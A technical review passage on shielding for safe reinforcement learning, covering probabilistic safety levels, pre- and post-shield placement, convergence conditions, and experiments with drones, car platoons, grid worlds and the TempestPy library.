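Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a strict guarantee in a different way. They add a number to each state, the "safety level", which is the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state that the agent may still incur from there. The agent starts with the overall limit as its level. Whenever it acts, it also chooses a level for each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

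- The average of the new levels, with each next state weighted by its probability, must not exceed the current level.
- No level may be lower than the computed minimum risk in that state.

In the coin-toss example, the agent starts with a level of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which permits the harmful action only on the left, or it can do the reverse. It can also assign 0.5 to both sides and take the harmful action half the time on each.

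This is compatible with the impossibility proof, because Heck and colleagues consider a shield that observes an agent from outside and must estimate what the agent would have done on other paths. Here, the agent commits in advance to how it will distribute its risk. This makes the learning problem larger, because the agent has to learn that distribution as well as how to act.

The guarantee holds only if the MDP has finitely many states and actions. The designer must also know all the transition probabilities that matter for safety, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a strong assumption. The limit must be achievable, and the computed minimum risks must not be lower than the true ones. Value iteration, the usual way of computing these risks, approaches the true values from below, so the researchers use variants that provide upper bounds.

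Under these assumptions, they prove that every policy that chooses its actions from the current state and safety level stays within the limit, both during and after training. If the minimum risks are exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best safe policy. In experiments with limits between 0.1% and 5%, the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly in two environments where the direct route was too dangerous.

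The guarantee limits how often the agent fails but does not rule out failure. With a limit of 1% per episode, an agent could still reach an unsafe state in about 100 of 10,000 training episodes.

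## Where the shield sits, and what it does to exploration

After computing which actions are safe, a designer has to decide where to put the shield in the learning loop. Researchers call a shield before the agent a pre-shield and one after it a post-shield.

Both come from the same computation, as *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out. Let A(s) be the set of safe actions in state s. Then

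- the pre-shield offers the agent A(s)
- the post-shield executes the agent's choice if it is in A(s), and otherwise executes another action from A(s)

Placement therefore makes no difference to what a shielded agent can do, but it can affect how well the agent learns.

### What each placement asks of the agent

A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, a technique called action masking, and can be hard to add to an algorithm without it. Q-learning, for example, estimates the return of each action in each state, and a masked version picks the allowed action with the highest estimate. Könighofer and colleagues note that masked versions also exist for deep Q-learning, which makes these estimates with a neural network, and for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probability of each action.

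A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished training and follows a fixed policy. The agent needs no information about the shield. During training, however, a careless implementation can cause two problems.

Suppose the drone is in cell 1A, where the deterministic shield blocks east. The agent chooses east, the shield sends the drone north, and the environment returns the reward for flying north. If the agent credits this reward to east alone, it learns nothing about flying north. Exploration can also slow down, because the shield may substitute an action the agent has already tried many times.

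Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed, to restore the link between action and reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar advice. For the agent's original choice, east, Alshiekh and colleagues consider either a punishment or the same reward as north. If the rewards are the same, the agent may conclude that east is as good as north, which is dangerous only once the shield is off. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe choices either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

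To help exploration, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe one, and substitutes a different action only if the whole list is unsafe. The agent can then update its estimates for several actions in one step. They tested this with a robot that had to visit two regions of a 15 × 9 grid while another robot circled the centre. Only the agent that ranked three actions and was not punished for unsafe choices found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or were punished learned a worse one.

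When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a common method is projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats projection as a third category, alongside masking and other kinds of replacement. If the largest safe angle is 10 degrees, choices of 15 and 60 degrees both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 15 was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this "action aliasing". A common remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

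Post-shields can also cause problems after training. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a system may oscillate at the edge of the safe region if its shield intervenes only at the last moment.

### Why learning can still converge

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges under a fixed shield. For a pre-shield, one deletes the blocked actions from the MDP. For a post-shield, let f(s, a) be the action that the shield executes when the agent chooses a in state s. The agent then faces an environment with

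P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, f(s, a))

R′(s, a) = R(s, f(s, a))

where P gives the transition probabilities and R the expected reward. This is another ordinary MDP, in which choosing east in cell 1A moves the drone north.

The argument has two conditions. First, the shield's replacement rule must not change over time. It may pick among safe actions at random, but always with the same probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues recompute their adaptive shields during training, so those shields do not meet this condition while they are still changing.

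Second, the agent must observe the shield's internal state if the shield's decisions depend on it. In the water tank, the shield's response to "close" depends on how long ago the valve opened. An agent that observes only the water level would see the same choice have different effects at different times. If the environment's current state already contains everything the shield uses, the agent needs no extra information.

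The algorithm converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best policy that is actually safe. The convergence argument also adds little for deep reinforcement learning, where the algorithms generally have no proof of convergence even without a shield, and it can't be used to predict how good the policy will be after limited training. In theory, punishing unsafe choices leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because the agent can avoid the punishment by choosing the safe action itself, but in the grid test the punished agents ended up with a worse path.

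### What a shield saves and what it hides

Shields can speed up learning because the agent spends less time on failed attempts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an environment that has three regions. One is a harmless dead end, one always leads to the goal, and one carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters the region that always leads to the goal in a third of its episodes. The shield blocks the other two, so every episode provides useful experience. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps.

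Shielding helps most when rewards are rare, but the benefit can be small. In one task, the shield mainly prevented collisions that were already very unlikely, and the trained agent was only marginally better with it.

A shield can also make learning worse. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states may help an agent generalise and learn its task. A strict shield prevents such visits, and it may also block the route with the highest reward.

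### Two drone tests with pre-shields

The two drone simulations in the 2025 review show both effects. Könighofer and colleagues trained the agents with masked PPO at its default settings and rewarded them for reaching the target.

In the test with a hostile second drone, the shield allowed no risk. On average over five runs of about 120,000 time steps, the shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. It never violated the safety rule. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield did that for the agent.

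In the test with wind, the researchers compared an unshielded agent with agents using three probabilistic shields, which all had a horizon of 20 steps but had different risk thresholds (ε) of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 per decision. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned a higher reward than the unshielded agent or the one with a threshold of 0.

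The routes help explain the rewards. The two shields that tolerated some risk let the drone fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone flew. With a threshold of 0, the drone had to go all the way around a building. The strictest shield therefore blocked a good route, while a little tolerance preserved most of the agent's freedom. However, part of the advantage over the unshielded agent comes from the scoring, because every crash lowered the reward. Both tests also used only pre-shields, so they don't show how placement affects the results.

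### Cars that learned better without a shield

Bloem and colleagues tested timed post-shields on a platoon of simulated cars in 2020. The lead car changed its acceleration at random, and a deep Q-learning agent controlled the cars behind it. In each time unit, the agent could make each car brake, hold its speed or accelerate. It earned between 0 and 1 per time unit, with more for shorter gaps, but lost 1 if any gap shrank to 5 metres or grew to 200. Each simulation ran for 2,000 time units or until a crash.

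The researchers compared agents with no shield, with a shield only after training, and with a shield during and after training:

| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward, shield only after training | Reward, shield throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

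No shielded platoon crashed. In all five cases, agents shielded only after training earned more reward than agents shielded throughout. They also earned more than unshielded agents in the cases with 2, 8 and 10 cars, where the unshielded agents crashed most often.

The paper gives the number of simulations as 1,000 in its text but 10,000 in the caption of its table. Only the lower number fits the average durations. Unshielded platoons of ten cars crashed 983 times and lasted an average of 544 time units. In 10,000 simulations, at least 9,017 would have run for the full 2,000 time units, making the average at least 1,803. The crash rate for ten cars was therefore about 98%, not the 10% implied by the caption.

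Bloem and colleagues noticed that, during training, unshielded agents exploited the low probability of extreme manoeuvres, such as the lead car reaching top speed and then braking to a halt. The shield has to guard against such manoeuvres however unlikely they are. This may explain why shielded agents earned less during training, but not the difference between the last two columns of the table, because both groups had a shield during the final test. Bloem and colleagues say more experiments are needed.

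### A study with the opposite result

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, found that agents did better with a shield during training. Three of the five authors had also worked on the platoon paper. In their paper, "pre-shielding" means that the shield is active during training, when it gives the agent a list of safe actions, and "post-shielding" means that it is active only after training. Their comparison is therefore mainly about when the shield is on, as are the last two columns of the platoon table.

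In experiments on five systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, agents trained with the shield outperformed agents that received it only after training. The systems were a random walk, a bouncing ball, a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. Training and evaluation were repeated ten times, with 1,000 test runs each time, and the experiments used penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for safety violations.

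The car task resembles the platoon, since the agent has to follow another car as closely as possible without crashing. An agent trained without a shield but run with one had a cost of 11,371 when the shield chose replacement actions at random. Choosing replacements to minimise cost reduced this only to 10,768. The agent trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912, 39% less than 11,371.

Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained with a shield learns a strategy that suits it, while an agent trained without one may rely on unsafe actions that the shield later overrides. This is plausible, but it applies equally to the platoon, where the result was the reverse. Several differences between the experiments could matter:

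- **Placement during training.** Brorholt and colleagues gave the agent a list of safe actions. Bloem and colleagues let it choose freely and overwrote its unsafe choices, which can disrupt learning.
- **Training data.** Each platoon episode began from random safe positions and speeds. Unshielded episodes ended at a crash, while shielded ones always ran for 2,000 time units, so the unshielded agents may have seen more varied starting situations.
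- **The learning problem.** The platoon agent controlled several cars at once, and with n following cars it had 3ⁿ combinations of actions to choose from. The car in the later study had three actions. The learning algorithms also differed.
- **Chance.** Bloem and colleagues note that their controllers settle into local optima, so results may vary between training runs. However, chance would have had to favour the same method in all five cases.

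Neither paper tests these explanations. To isolate the effect of placement, researchers would have to train the same agent on the same task with both kinds of shield.

### Removing the shield after training

Carr and colleagues asked whether an agent still needs its shield once it has learned the task. They used six grid-based tasks in which the agent could observe only part of its surroundings, so the shield had to keep track of every state the agent might be in. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. In some runs, they switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by gradually lowering the probability that it was active. They counted at most one violation per episode and averaged the totals over the six tasks:

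| Training method | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

An agent whose shield was removed gradually earned nearly the same reward as one that kept its shield. Removing the shield suddenly worked much less well because the agent had relied on it and had not learned which actions to avoid. During gradual removal, the agent received occasional penalties for unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most of them.

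Even removing the shield gradually gives up the shield's guarantee, and a few violations remained. Carr and colleagues suggest gradual removal for cases where the shield is too strict and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical to safety. Removing the shield can also make the trained neural network easier to verify, because the analysis can leave the shield out.

### Tools for adding a shield

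Researchers outside the groups that develop shields have rarely used them. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, Stefan Pranger and Bettina Könighofer mainly blame a lack of convenient software. To their knowledge, their own program Tempest was the only tool for computing shields for probabilistic environments. Most people who work on reinforcement learning use Python, but Tempest ran from the command line, and users had to write their own code to connect its output to a learning algorithm.

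Their new library, TempestPy, makes this connection through Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. It supports both placements. The pre-shield supplies an action mask and needs an algorithm that accepts one. The post-shield works with any algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that its corrections may bias what the agent learns. Users can choose how it replaces a blocked action, for example by always braking, taking the lowest-risk action, or taking the safe action that the agent rates highest.

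They tested the library in two grid worlds, with five runs for each setting. On a slippery path beside lava, shielded agents with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but fell into the lava throughout training. In the other grid world, the unshielded agent never learned to reliably avoid an adversary that could catch it. All the shielded agents used pre-shields, so these tests don't compare the two placements.

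Outside the grid worlds supplied with TempestPy, users still have to write the formal model and a function that matches each observation to a state in that model. The current version also has to represent every state individually, which restricts it to small models.
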